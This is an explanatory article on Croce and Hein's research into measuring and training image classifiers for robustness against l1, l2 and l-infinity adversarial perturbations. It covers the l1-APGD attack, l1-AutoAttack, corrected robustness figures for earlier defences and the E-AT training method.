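# Francesco Croce on measuring and training image classifiers for robustness to several lp threat models

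## Choosing the threat models: why robustness to one norm is not enough

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck", the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers who build defences usually decide beforehand which alterations the attacker may make, and they call this set the threat model. A classifier can do well under the threat model it was trained for and fail almost completely under a different one.

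Francesco Croce, now an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland, worked on this problem as a doctoral student of Matthias Hein in Tübingen. There, Croce also developed AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) built l1-APGD, a stronger attack for l1-bounded changes, which had been neglected, and found that earlier tests had overstated robustness to them. That attack allowed Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, to train and test models against three kinds of change together.

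### What each norm permits

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving d = 3072 values between 0 and 1. Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves 3072 differences, which a norm combines into a single size. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute differences. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference. An lp-ball of radius epsilon contains every change whose lp norm is at most epsilon.

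Suppose a grey image has ten by ten pixels, each with a value of 0.5, and the perturbation limits are 0.5 in l1, 0.4 in l2 and 0.05 in l-infinity.

| Change to the grey image | l1 size (limit 0.5) | l2 size (limit 0.4) | l-infinity size (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes to white (+0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sixteen pixels brighten by 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All hundred pixels brighten by 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

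The white dot satisfies only the l1 limit, the faint patch only the l2 limit, and the overall brightening only the l-infinity limit. l1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, which only the l1-ball of the three allows, but the l1 limit does not require this. Adding 0.005 to every pixel would also use up the budget of 0.5. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped how far an l1 attack may move any single value. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success.

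The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. At these radii, neither the l-infinity ball nor the l1 ball contains the other. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps on that scale. An attacker who moves all 3072 values by eight steps makes a change whose l1 size is 3072 × 8/255, or about 96.4, which is about eight times the l1 limit. An attacker who stays within the l1 limit can change twelve values from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is about 32 times the l-infinity limit.

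Neither the l1-ball nor the l-infinity ball contains the other, because the l1 radius of 12 lies between 8/255 and 96.4. The largest difference cannot exceed the sum of all the differences, so with an l1 radius of 8/255 or less, the l1-ball would sit inside the l-infinity ball. With an l1 radius of 96.4 or more, the l-infinity ball would sit inside the l1-ball. The l2-ball does not nest with either of them. Changing one value by 0.5 exceeds the l-infinity limit, and spreading the same l2 length evenly over the image gives an l1 norm of about 27.7, above the limit of 12.

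The radii are conventions, and not all papers follow them. *S2O* (2026), which presents a method for improving adversarial training, reports results at two sets of radii. Both sets use an l1 radius of 12, but one combines it with an l∞ radius of 2/255 and an l2 radius of 0.5, and the other with 8/255 and 1.5. Robust accuracies from different papers are comparable only if they were measured at the same radii.

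### Attacking a model and training it to resist

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, and Croce and Hein start from it too:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and S the set of permitted changes. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that increases the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

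Computing the exact inner maximum is infeasible for a large network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. Under an l-infinity limit, it moves every value by the same small amount in that direction. It then projects any value more than epsilon from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats the process. Adversarial training runs such an attack on every batch of training images and updates the model on the altered images. Croce and Hein use ten attack steps per batch on CIFAR-10, which accounts for much of the computation.

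Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD seldom misses a much worse perturbation, at least in l-infinity. It isn't proof, so the robust accuracy measured with any attack is still an upper bound on the true value. Before *Mind the Box*, PGD had no settled form for l1.

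If the loss were small for every δ in S, no permitted change could fool the model, but this would not guarantee robustness to changes outside S.

### What happens outside the ball

Croce and Hein evaluated a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, that was adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. It classifies 83.7% of unaltered test images correctly and 48.1% under l-infinity attack. Its accuracy under l2 attack is 59.8%, even though it wasn't trained against l2 attacks, but under l1 attack it drops to 7.7%.

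The model's union robustness, the share of images that withstand all three attacks, is only 7.7%. Averaging its three robust accuracies gives 38.5%, which suggests partial success.

Average robust accuracy and union robustness can differ widely. Suppose that, of five test images, images 1, 2 and 3 withstand the l-infinity attack, images 1 to 4 withstand the l2 attack, and images 1 and 4 withstand the l1 attack. The robust accuracies are 60%, 80% and 40%, and their average is 60%. Only image 1 withstands all three attacks, so union robustness is 20%. If images 1 and 2 had withstood the l1 attack instead, the three accuracies and their average would be the same, but union robustness would be 40%. Union robustness therefore cannot be calculated from the three separate accuracies. They give only an upper limit, since, as *S2O* also notes, union robustness can never exceed the lowest of them.

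Real models behave in the same way. Croce and Hein report these figures, in percent, for three ResNet-18s, each of them a single-norm robust model:

| Norm used in training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| l2 | 29.8 | 68.6 | 27.5 | 42.0 | 23.1 |
| l1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 | 49.0 | 22.0 |

The l2-trained model's union score is more than four points below its worst single-norm score, because some images that withstand the l1 attack are misclassified under the l-infinity attack. The l1-trained model's average score is seven points higher than the l2-trained model's, but its union score is no higher.

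Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had already argued that the average is the wrong measure for security, since an attacker will choose whichever change works on each image. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) still uses the union as the stricter score, reporting 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against 37.52% and 35.84% for two rival methods. But the union only covers attacks that use one norm per image. When Tramèr and Boneh let an attack split its budget between l1 and l-infinity changes, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained on both fell slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

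### Why robustness does not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to l-infinity attacks conflicts with robustness to l1 attacks in a simple setting. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and d faint features. Each faint feature is noise shifted towards the label by a tiny amount η, but their sum is informative when d is large. An l-infinity change of 2η shifts every faint feature towards the wrong label and barely changes the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the faint features is vulnerable to l-infinity attacks. An l1 change of 2 flips the strong feature but is negligible when spread over the faint ones, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature is vulnerable to l1 attacks. By their theorem, every classifier, including one that uses both kinds of feature, has an error of at least one half when averaged over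 the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

Photographs don't have the structure the proof assumes, so it is weak evidence about them. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l1, Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity-trained model had 71.0% robust accuracy in its own norm and 16.4% in l1. A model trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image reached 61.1% in the union, compared with a ceiling of 66.2% based on separately trained models. Training for both norms at once therefore loses some robust accuracy, but most of the drop in l1 came from leaving l1 out of the training.

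A model can learn a crude defense that works only against the norm it was trained on. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a black background, the first layer of their l-infinity-trained network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about epsilon. Most pixels are black, and an l-infinity attack cannot raise them above the threshold. An l1 attack raises a few of them well above it, and accuracy falls from 91.1% to 12.1%.

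The same pattern appears with larger images and with attacks that are not defined by a norm. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against adversarially trained models on 100 ImageNet classes. Training against strong elastic deformations, which warp the picture, generally raised accuracy against strong warping and lowered it against all the other attacks. Training in l2 gave slightly less protection against l-infinity attacks than l-infinity training did, but more against everything else. They also warn that comparing attacks at only one radius each can mislead, which applies to any table like the one above. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten RobustBench models and found that their worst-case accuracy across norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their l-infinity accuracy. The l-infinity-trained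 models that it profiles were consistently weakest against l1 attacks.

### The case for all the norms, and the case against norms

Croce and Hein argue that safety-critical systems need robustness to all lp norms simultaneously. They include l1 in particular because its sparse changes leave most of the image as it was, so, as they argue in the earlier paper, these changes should not alter the decision either. They also want to reduce computation. Adversarial training already takes a lot of it, the best robust models use ever larger networks, and attacking in all three norms for every batch nearly triples the computation. This is why they are interested in fine-tuning models that are already robust to one norm, and in E-AT, which attacks in only two.

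The standing objection is that lp distance may be the wrong thing to care about. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling one. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture because the viewers do not mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in any lp norm.

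Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how well lp distance matches the similarity people see. Slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images that still looked alike were at least 15.8 apart in l2 and 0.87 in l-infinity, far more than the radii of 0.5 and 8/255 that Croce and Hein use. Croce and Hein's three balls therefore leave out many changes that people would hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues also built images that were close in norm but designed to look different, and asked people to label them. Accuracy fell from 93% to 57% at an l2 distance of 6, and from 91% to 36% at an l-infinity distance of 0.1. Those distances are twelve times and about three times Croce and Hein's radii, and Sharif and colleagues grant that smaller ones might not fool anybody. They did not test l1.

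A better measure is hard to find. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports experiments on how people notice small image changes. It warns against pixel norms, and also against two obvious replacements, structural similarity and distances between neural-network representations. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for richer notions of similarity. But norms do provide an explicit threat model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so two groups can at least test the same thing.

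The objection weakens the appeal to safety-critical systems more than it weakens the measurements. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) treats norm-bounded attacks as a game for basic research, with the radius small enough that the altered image keeps its class, and denies that they model real-world security. On that reading, a classifier that fails inside the ball has made a mistake, whether or not an attacker would exploit it, but passing does not show that it is safe. A union of three balls is a harder version of this game, and a network cannot win it with a trick like the MNIST threshold, which works in only one norm. Croce and Hein also tested whether training for the union helps against changes that no lp-ball describes.

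## Testing a model against l1 attacks

Before 2021, the l1 versions of PGD were weak attacks because of how they enforced two limits. The perturbed image must lie in the l1-ball around the original image, and its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, inside the image box [0,1]^d. The attacks applied these limits one after the other, and Croce and Hein showed that this leaves part of the allowed l1 perturbation unused.

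The box constraint, which keeps every value between 0 and 1, matters little for l-infinity attacks because no value moves by more than 8/255. Only values already close to 0 or 1 can reach the edge. The l1-ball of radius 12, by contrast, contains points where a single value has moved by 12, which is twelve times the allowed range.

### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

Let u be the image PGD produces after a gradient step, before the projection. SLIDE (the l1 attack of Tramèr and Boneh) and a similar attack by Maini, Wong and Kolter both moved u to the nearest point of the l1-ball around the original image x, then clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1.

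Projecting onto an l1-ball means subtracting the same amount λ from the size of every change and cancelling the changes smaller than λ, with λ set so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to the radius. Take an image with two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), a proposal u = (1.9, 0.8) and a radius of 0.3. The proposed changes are 1.0 and 0.3. Subtracting λ = 0.7 leaves 0.3 and 0, so the nearest point of the ball is (1.2, 0.5), and clipping to [0, 1] turns it into (1.0, 0.5). The final change has an l1 size of 0.1, which leaves two thirds of the radius unused, and the second value has not moved, although raising it would have increased the loss.

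Croce and Hein's exact projection takes account of the room that each value has before it hits the edge of the box. Call this room γ: it is 1 − x for a value that is going up and x for one that is going down. The projected image z is then

$$z_i = x_i + \operatorname{sign}(u_i - x_i)\,\max\{0,\ \min\{|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\}$$

If the changes sum to no more than the radius after each is cut to its available room, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes them sum to exactly the radius. In the example, the rooms are 0.1 and 0.5, and λ = 0.1 gives changes of 0.1 and 0.2. The result is (1.0, 0.7), which uses the full radius of 0.3. It is also closer to u than the old answer, at a Euclidean distance of 0.91 instead of 0.95.

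Finding λ takes O(d log d) time, the same as the ordinary projection onto the l1-ball, because the slowest step is sorting. The total change is a piecewise linear function of λ that falls as λ grows, and its slope can change only where λ equals |u − x| or |u − x| − γ for one of the d values. The algorithm sorts these 2d numbers, goes through them in order until the total reaches the radius, and solves a linear equation for λ on the last piece.

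Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection always ends up at least as far from x in l1 as the old method does, and strictly further under fairly weak conditions. The old method can still reach every permitted image, since both methods leave such images unchanged, although Croce and Hein describe it as hiding part of the allowed set. But an l1 attack takes large steps on few values, and after such steps the old method keeps landing well inside the ball. In a simulation with random images, this happened with steps that changed fewer than 50 values, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10. Using the exact projection in SLIDE and in Maini and colleagues' attack made both slightly stronger.

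Shirian and colleagues measured the effect of late clipping in a harsher case. They attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255 on the change to any single value. l1-APGD fooled the network on 92.2% of the images when it respected the cap at every step, but on only 46.7% when they applied the cap just to the finished perturbation, because the attack could not then move the clipped-off budget to other pixels.

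### The steepest step inside the box

An attack also has to select which values to change. PGD treats the loss near the current image as linear, with gradient w, and finds the change δ that maximizes the sum of the products w_i δ_i. If the l1-ball were the only limit, the best choice would be to spend the entire budget on the value with the largest gradient, since changing any value by the same amount uses the same share of the budget, and changing that one increases the sum most. In an actual image, however, that value can change by at most 1 before it reaches the end of its allowed range.

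With the box included, a greedy method gives the solution. It sorts the values from largest to smallest gradient magnitude, then pushes each in turn all the way to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, until the budget runs out. The last value moves only as far as the remaining budget allows. For x = (0.9, 0.5), a radius of 0.3 and a gradient of (3, −2), the first value rises by 0.1 to 1.0, and the remaining 0.2 lowers the second value to 0.3. Moving any of that budget from a larger gradient to a smaller one would reduce the gain.

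At radius 12 this step changes about 25 values. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average before reaching 0 or 1, so a budget of 12 is enough for about 24 of them. The budget usually runs out before the last value reaches its limit, on average 1/3 short, which brings the expected number to 12.33 / 0.5, or 24.67. Croce and Hein obtain the same number from the exact probability distribution. The estimate hardly changes for photographs, whose values are not evenly spread. A value x can move by x in one direction and 1 − x in the other, so the average is still 0.5 as long as the gradient is equally likely to point up or down.

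SLIDE's choice of 31 values, or 1% of the total, is therefore sensible, although Tramèr and Boneh chose to change many values at once for efficiency. The best number differs from model to model, though. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE on 12 models with five settings between 0.1% and 10%. The 1% setting was best on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. Someone who tests a new defence with the default setting may unknowingly overstate its robustness.

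### How l1-APGD searches

Changing only 25 of 3072 values at a time would be too slow for an attack that has perhaps 100 steps, so l1-APGD starts by changing many values and later changes fewer. In each step it moves the values with the largest gradients by the same amount, then applies the exact projection. At the start it moves a fifth of all values, about 614, and the step's total l1 size equals the radius. At radius 12, each of these values moves by about 0.02, or five of the 255 levels in an image file.

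After every 4% of its steps, l1-APGD updates the number of values and the step size. For the new number, it counts how many values in the highest-loss image so far differ from the original, and divides by 1.5. If the new number is at least 95% of the old one, it divides the step size by 1.5, but never goes below a tenth of the radius. Otherwise, it resets the step size to the full radius and restarts the search from the highest-loss image.

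Suppose the best image differs from the original in 600 values, so each of the next steps changes 400. If the best image differs in 450 values at the following check, the number changed per step drops to 300 and the step size returns to 12. If it still differs in 585, the number drops only to 390, and a step size of 12 shrinks to 8. The reasoning is that once the number levels off, the search has settled on a region and needs finer steps. While the number is still falling, sparser steps can reach parts of the allowed set that earlier ones could not, so large steps remain useful. Towards the end, the updates change about 24 values on average, close to the theoretical figure, although no rule requires this.

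The full version also starts in a larger ball, spending the first 30% of its steps at three times the real radius, the next 30% at twice the radius and the last 40% at the real one. At each change, it projects the current image onto the smaller set. Only images from the last phase count as attacks. The images with the highest loss tend to lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set. A search confined to that set may need many steps to find them, but in a larger ball they are interior points.

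On 11 of 12 models, l1-APGD with 100 steps gave the lowest robust accuracy of all the attacks tested. On one l2-trained model, for example, it reduced accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. On a small network, l1-APGD took 27 seconds for 1,000 images, about as long as SLIDE. The attack of Brendel and colleagues, usually the next strongest, took 149 seconds.

### Four attacks in one test

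l1-AutoAttack combines l1-APGD with two other methods, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. All the settings are fixed in advance, so nobody has to tune them for a particular defence. There are four parts:

- l1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, with five random starts of 100 steps each. The restarts protect against an unlucky starting point.
- l1-APGD on the targeted DLR loss, again with five starts. This loss is a ratio of differences between the model's class scores, so it does not change if the model multiplies all its scores by ten. Cross-entropy gradients can shrink to almost nothing when a model is extremely confident.
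- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that turns the image into each of the nine likeliest wrong classes. It does not search at a fixed radius, so it can succeed where climbing the loss inside the ball gets stuck.
- l1-Square Attack, which uses no gradients and needs only the model's output scores, with 5,000 queries per image. It covers defences whose gradients mislead the other three.

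Croce and Hein also adapted Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs, from l2 and l-infinity to l1. At each step it picks two random square windows in the image, removes the existing change from one, and puts that budget, plus any unused budget, into the other. The attack keeps the result if it reduces the correct class's lead over the others. Clipping to the image box worked badly in l1 here as well, so the new version triples the whole change and then projects it exactly, which cancels the small changes and keeps the large ones. It beat two other black-box attacks on all 12 models.

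The reason for including it is gradient obfuscation. A model's gradients can be a poor guide to how its loss behaves even a short distance away, so gradient-based attacks fail even though changes that would fool the model exist. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed a defence in 2020 that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch signals on or off abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect this. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of their model and of MSD, a model trained on attacks in all three norms, under each part of l1-AutoAttack at radius 12.

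| Attack | MSD model | Xiao and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 79.4 |
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| l1-APGD, targeted DLR | 47.4 | 33.4 |
| Targeted FAB | 53.5 | 78.6 |
| l1-Square Attack | 63.5 | 20.2 |
| All four together | 46.5 | 16.9 |

Square Attack is the weakest part against MSD but by far the strongest against the obfuscated model. Targeted FAB fooled the obfuscated model on only eight of the 794 images the model had classified correctly, so a researcher using only FAB would have called the model almost perfectly robust. The gradient-based parts still fool the model on 33 images that Square Attack does not.

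### Corrected figures for earlier defences

Croce and Hein ran l1-AutoAttack at radius 12 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images against 12 models. Earlier papers had reported l1 robustness for five of these models. MSD and AVG, both trained on all three norms, come from Maini and colleagues, and a third multi-norm model comes from Madaan, Shin and Hwang. The other two, one from Kim, Tack and Hwang and one from Xu and Yang, were trained against l-infinity attacks.

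| Model | Reported l1 robust accuracy (%) | With l1-AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| AVG | 54.0 | 46.8 |
| MSD | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2 | 15.1 |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6 | 7.6 |

With 1,000 images, the standard error of a figure near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points. The drops of 6.5 and 7.2 points for MSD and AVG are too large to be sampling error, even if the original tests used other images. The 3.1-point drop for Madaan and colleagues is less certain. The comparison for Kim and colleagues is looser because they could not share their model, so Croce and Hein retrained it from the published code. Still, the last two models do badly even at a radius of 8, with 30.1% and 21.0%.

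l1-AutoAttack may still miss some images that other attacks can break. Croce and Hein compared it with a pool of five rival attacks, counting an image as broken if any of the five broke it. The pool had more than twice the computing budget. l1-AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy on seven of the 12 models, the same on one, and a higher one on four, by at most 0.7 points. One of those four had been trained by Croce and Hein on l1-APGD, which is part of l1-AutoAttack. On that model the rivals reached 59.7% and l1-AutoAttack 60.3%. Croce and Hein suspect that the model had slightly overfitted to the attack used in its training. Although the 0.6-point gap is too small to change the overall result, it is a good reason to include an unrelated attack whenever training and testing share a method.

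The correction also affects union robustness. In their 2022 paper, Croce and Hein tested the original MSD model in all three norms with the two APGD attacks. Maini and colleagues had reported that 47.0% of images withstood all three kinds of attack, but only 41.4% did in the new test. The model's l-infinity accuracy alone was 43.1% in that test, so its union accuracy could not have been as high as reported.

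### One radius, and how concentrated the changes are

A test at radius 12 doesn't measure robust accuracy at radius 6 or 20. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticize AutoAttack for testing only one radius at a time. They use attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius. An algorithm picks a combination of these attacks for a chosen number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). They built the combinations using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

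In l1, their combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. These scores cover the whole range of radii, which suits a method designed for that purpose. At AutoAttack's usual single radius, the combination with 12,000 queries was at least as strong on 10 of the 13, and robust accuracy was on average 0.6 points lower than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack needed between 219 and 3,682 queries on these models, so the larger budget explains some of the advantage. The new combination is also largely based on the old attack, since it uses 9,000 of its 12,000 queries for a version of l1-APGD that adjusts the radius as it runs and keeps the exact projection.

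Their objection to a single radius is well founded, because model rankings change with the radius. At the usual l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an l-infinity-trained model beats one of Maini and colleagues' multi-norm models by 71.1% to 58.9%, but the multi-norm model is ahead at larger radii. Croce and Hein also tested the 12 models at radius 8, where Kim and colleagues' model beats the obfuscated one by 30.1% to 22.4%. At radius 12, Kim and colleagues' model loses to it by 15.1% to 16.9%.

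Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that their test is unreliable for defences with obfuscated gradients, so l1-AutoAttack remains the safer choice for a model like that of Xiao and colleagues.

A single l1 figure also does not measure how concentrated the successful changes are. Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each value, and their attacks kept nearly all their success on ordinary models, with l1 budgets of 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet. With a cap of 4/255, l1-APGD still fooled an ImageNet network on 85.0% of the images, down from 89.0% without the cap. The capped changes were still sparse. At equal l1 size, they were spread over the equivalent of about 1,770 of the image's roughly 150,000 values, compared with 215 for the uncapped changes.

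On another ImageNet network, a vision transformer, l1-APGD fooled more images with a cap of 32/255 (78.8%) than without one (63.5%). Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect search would do at least as well without it. A single run of l1-APGD evidently misses many changes that would work, at least on that network. On the first ImageNet network, repeating the uncapped attack up to five times raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4% on a set of 700 images, which supports using repeated starts in l1-AutoAttack.

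Adversarially trained models vary more. l1-APGD kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 on Croce and Hein's l1-trained model and 64/255 on the MSD model. None of the caps preserved that much on two l-infinity-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, which makes sense because a tight cap confines the attacker to small changes of the kind these models are trained to resist. SLIDE did keep all its success at 4/255 on the ImageNet transformer, but without a cap it had fooled the model on only 6.0% of images, compared with 20.8% for l1-APGD, so it had probably missed most of the concentrated changes that work.

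## Training for three norms by attacking in two

Adversarial training needs an attack that finds damaging changes within about ten steps, and the l1 attacks available before *Mind the Box* were too weak for this. Croce and Hein report that Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a CIFAR-10 model on l1 changes alone and reached less than 8% robust accuracy at radius 12.

### Why l1 training used to collapse

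Croce and Hein reproduced the failure by training a CIFAR-10 model on ten-step SLIDE. During training, they tested it with the same attack and with 100-step l1-APGD. At first the model withstood both. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to nearly zero while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high, so testing with SLIDE alone would have missed the failure.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in 2020 for l-infinity training with a one-step attack. In l1 training, even a ten-step attack did not prevent it.

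Croce and Hein trained with ten steps of l1-APGD, using the version that stays at the real radius throughout. The attack started by moving 5% of the values instead of 20%. This training produced the l1-trained ResNet-18 from the earlier comparisons, which has 60.3% robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack, 8.4 points above the best previous model.

Croce and Hein had no definite explanation, but they suspected that SLIDE, which changes a fixed number of values per step, keeps producing changes of about the same sparsity, so the model is never trained on the rest of the allowed set. l1-APGD adapts that number to each image. Others had already varied it at random. Tramèr and Boneh did so with 20 steps, and Maini and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) that it reduced gradient obfuscation.

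Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), traced the problem to coordinate descent, which changes only the few values with the largest gradients. This strongly favours sparse changes, and a model that overfits to them becomes vulnerable to denser ones. On this account, the sparsity itself causes the problem more than the lack of variety does. One of Croce and Hein's own experiments also suggests this. When they made SLIDE change 5% of the values per step instead of 1%, training no longer collapsed, even though the number of values was still fixed. However, robust accuracy reached only about 50%, which they attributed to the weaker attack.

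Jiang and colleagues proposed Fast-EG-l1, which takes a single step that moves every value in proportion to its gradient, then projects the result into the l1-ball. On CIFAR-10 at radius 12, it reached 50.3% robust accuracy after 0.67 hours of training, compared with 55.8% after 2.58 hours for multi-step APGD training. FGSM-RS, an older one-step method, reached 36.3%. But Fast-EG-l1 trains at twice the test radius, and when trained at radius 12 it reached only 38.2%. Much of its advantage over FGSM-RS therefore depends on the larger radius.

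The explanation does not extend to every sparse attack. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied l0 attacks, which limit how many pixels may change. One-step training also collapses with these attacks, but it does so because the attack changes the wrong pixels.

Before l1-APGD, the models with the best l1 robustness were trained on several norms at once. This makes sense if overfitting to sparse changes causes the collapse, because the l-infinity attacks add dense changes to the training.

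### Four earlier ways to train for the union

Croce and Hein compare their method with four others, which differ in how they attack a batch:

- MAX, from Tramèr and Boneh, runs a separate attack in each of the three norms and trains on whichever changed image has the highest loss. It optimizes the worst case directly and costs nearly three times as much as training for one norm.
- AVG, also from Tramèr and Boneh, runs the same three attacks but trains on all the results, adding up the three losses. The cost is similar to that of MAX, but no finished attack goes to waste.
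- MSD, from Maini and colleagues, runs one attack that can switch norms as it goes. At each step it tries an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity move and keeps the one that raises the loss most. All three moves use the same gradient, so the cost is only about double.
- SAT, or stochastic adversarial training, from Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch and attacks only in that norm. It costs no more than single-norm training, but Madaan and colleagues reported that it did not work very well.

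All four spend some of their effort on l2 attacks. Croce and Hein argue that this effort is unnecessary.

### The geometric argument

Suppose a classifier withstands every change in the l1-ball of radius 12 and every change in the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. An l2 attacker can still succeed with a change that lies outside both balls. The shortest such change moves one value by just over 8/255 and divides the rest of the l1 budget evenly among the other 3,071 values, about 0.0039 each. Its l2 length is

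$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} \approx 0.22$$

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two radii and d is 3072. The target l2 radius is 0.5, so robustness to the two balls alone guarantees less than half of it.

For an affine classifier, the guarantee covers a much larger region. Such a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so averaging two changes to an image averages their effects on the scores. If neither change can lift a wrong class above the correct one, their average cannot either. An affine classifier that withstands every change in both balls therefore also withstands every change in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points in the two balls.

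For example, suppose one change moves a single value by 0.064, well within the l1 limit, and another moves all the other values by 0.008, well within the l-infinity limit. Their average moves the single value by 0.032 and the rest by 0.004. This average exceeds both limits, with an l-infinity size of 0.032 (the limit is 0.0314) and an l1 size of 12.3, but an affine classifier that withstands the two original changes must also withstand their average.

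Croce and Hein had worked out how large an l2-ball fits inside the hull in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), where they used the result to train small networks with guarantees for every such norm. The radius is

$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or 0.614. Croce and Hein print 0.6178, apparently a slip, but both numbers are comfortably above 0.5.

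A shorter calculation gives almost the same radius. Let w be the weights that determine the correct class's lead over a rival class. An l1 attack can reduce the lead by at most ε₁ times the largest absolute weight, and an l-infinity attack by at most ε∞ times the sum of the absolute weights. An l2 attack of radius r can reduce it by at most r times the Euclidean length of w. The square of that length is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. If neither of the first two attacks can eliminate the lead, the lead is larger than both of their maximum reductions. It is therefore also larger than the geometric mean of those reductions, which is at least √(ε₁ε∞) times the length of w. This means that an l2 attack of radius √(ε₁ε∞), about 0.614, cannot succeed either.

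The theorem doesn't account for the image box, so even an affine classifier that passes every l1 and l-infinity test inside the box could in some cases fail an l2 test at radius 0.5.

The averaging argument is harder to extend to neural networks. A network with ReLU activations, which pass on positive signals and set negative ones to zero, is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the space of images into regions and applies a different affine function in each. The argument works inside one region, but two changes to an image and their average can land in three different regions, and then the result is not guaranteed. Croce and Hein therefore only conjecture that it holds approximately for networks. The ResNet-18s in their experiments use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, so they are not even piecewise affine.

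Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), relies on this conjecture. It attacks each batch in either l1 or l-infinity, never in l2, as long as the radius from the formula is larger than the l2 radius the model must withstand.

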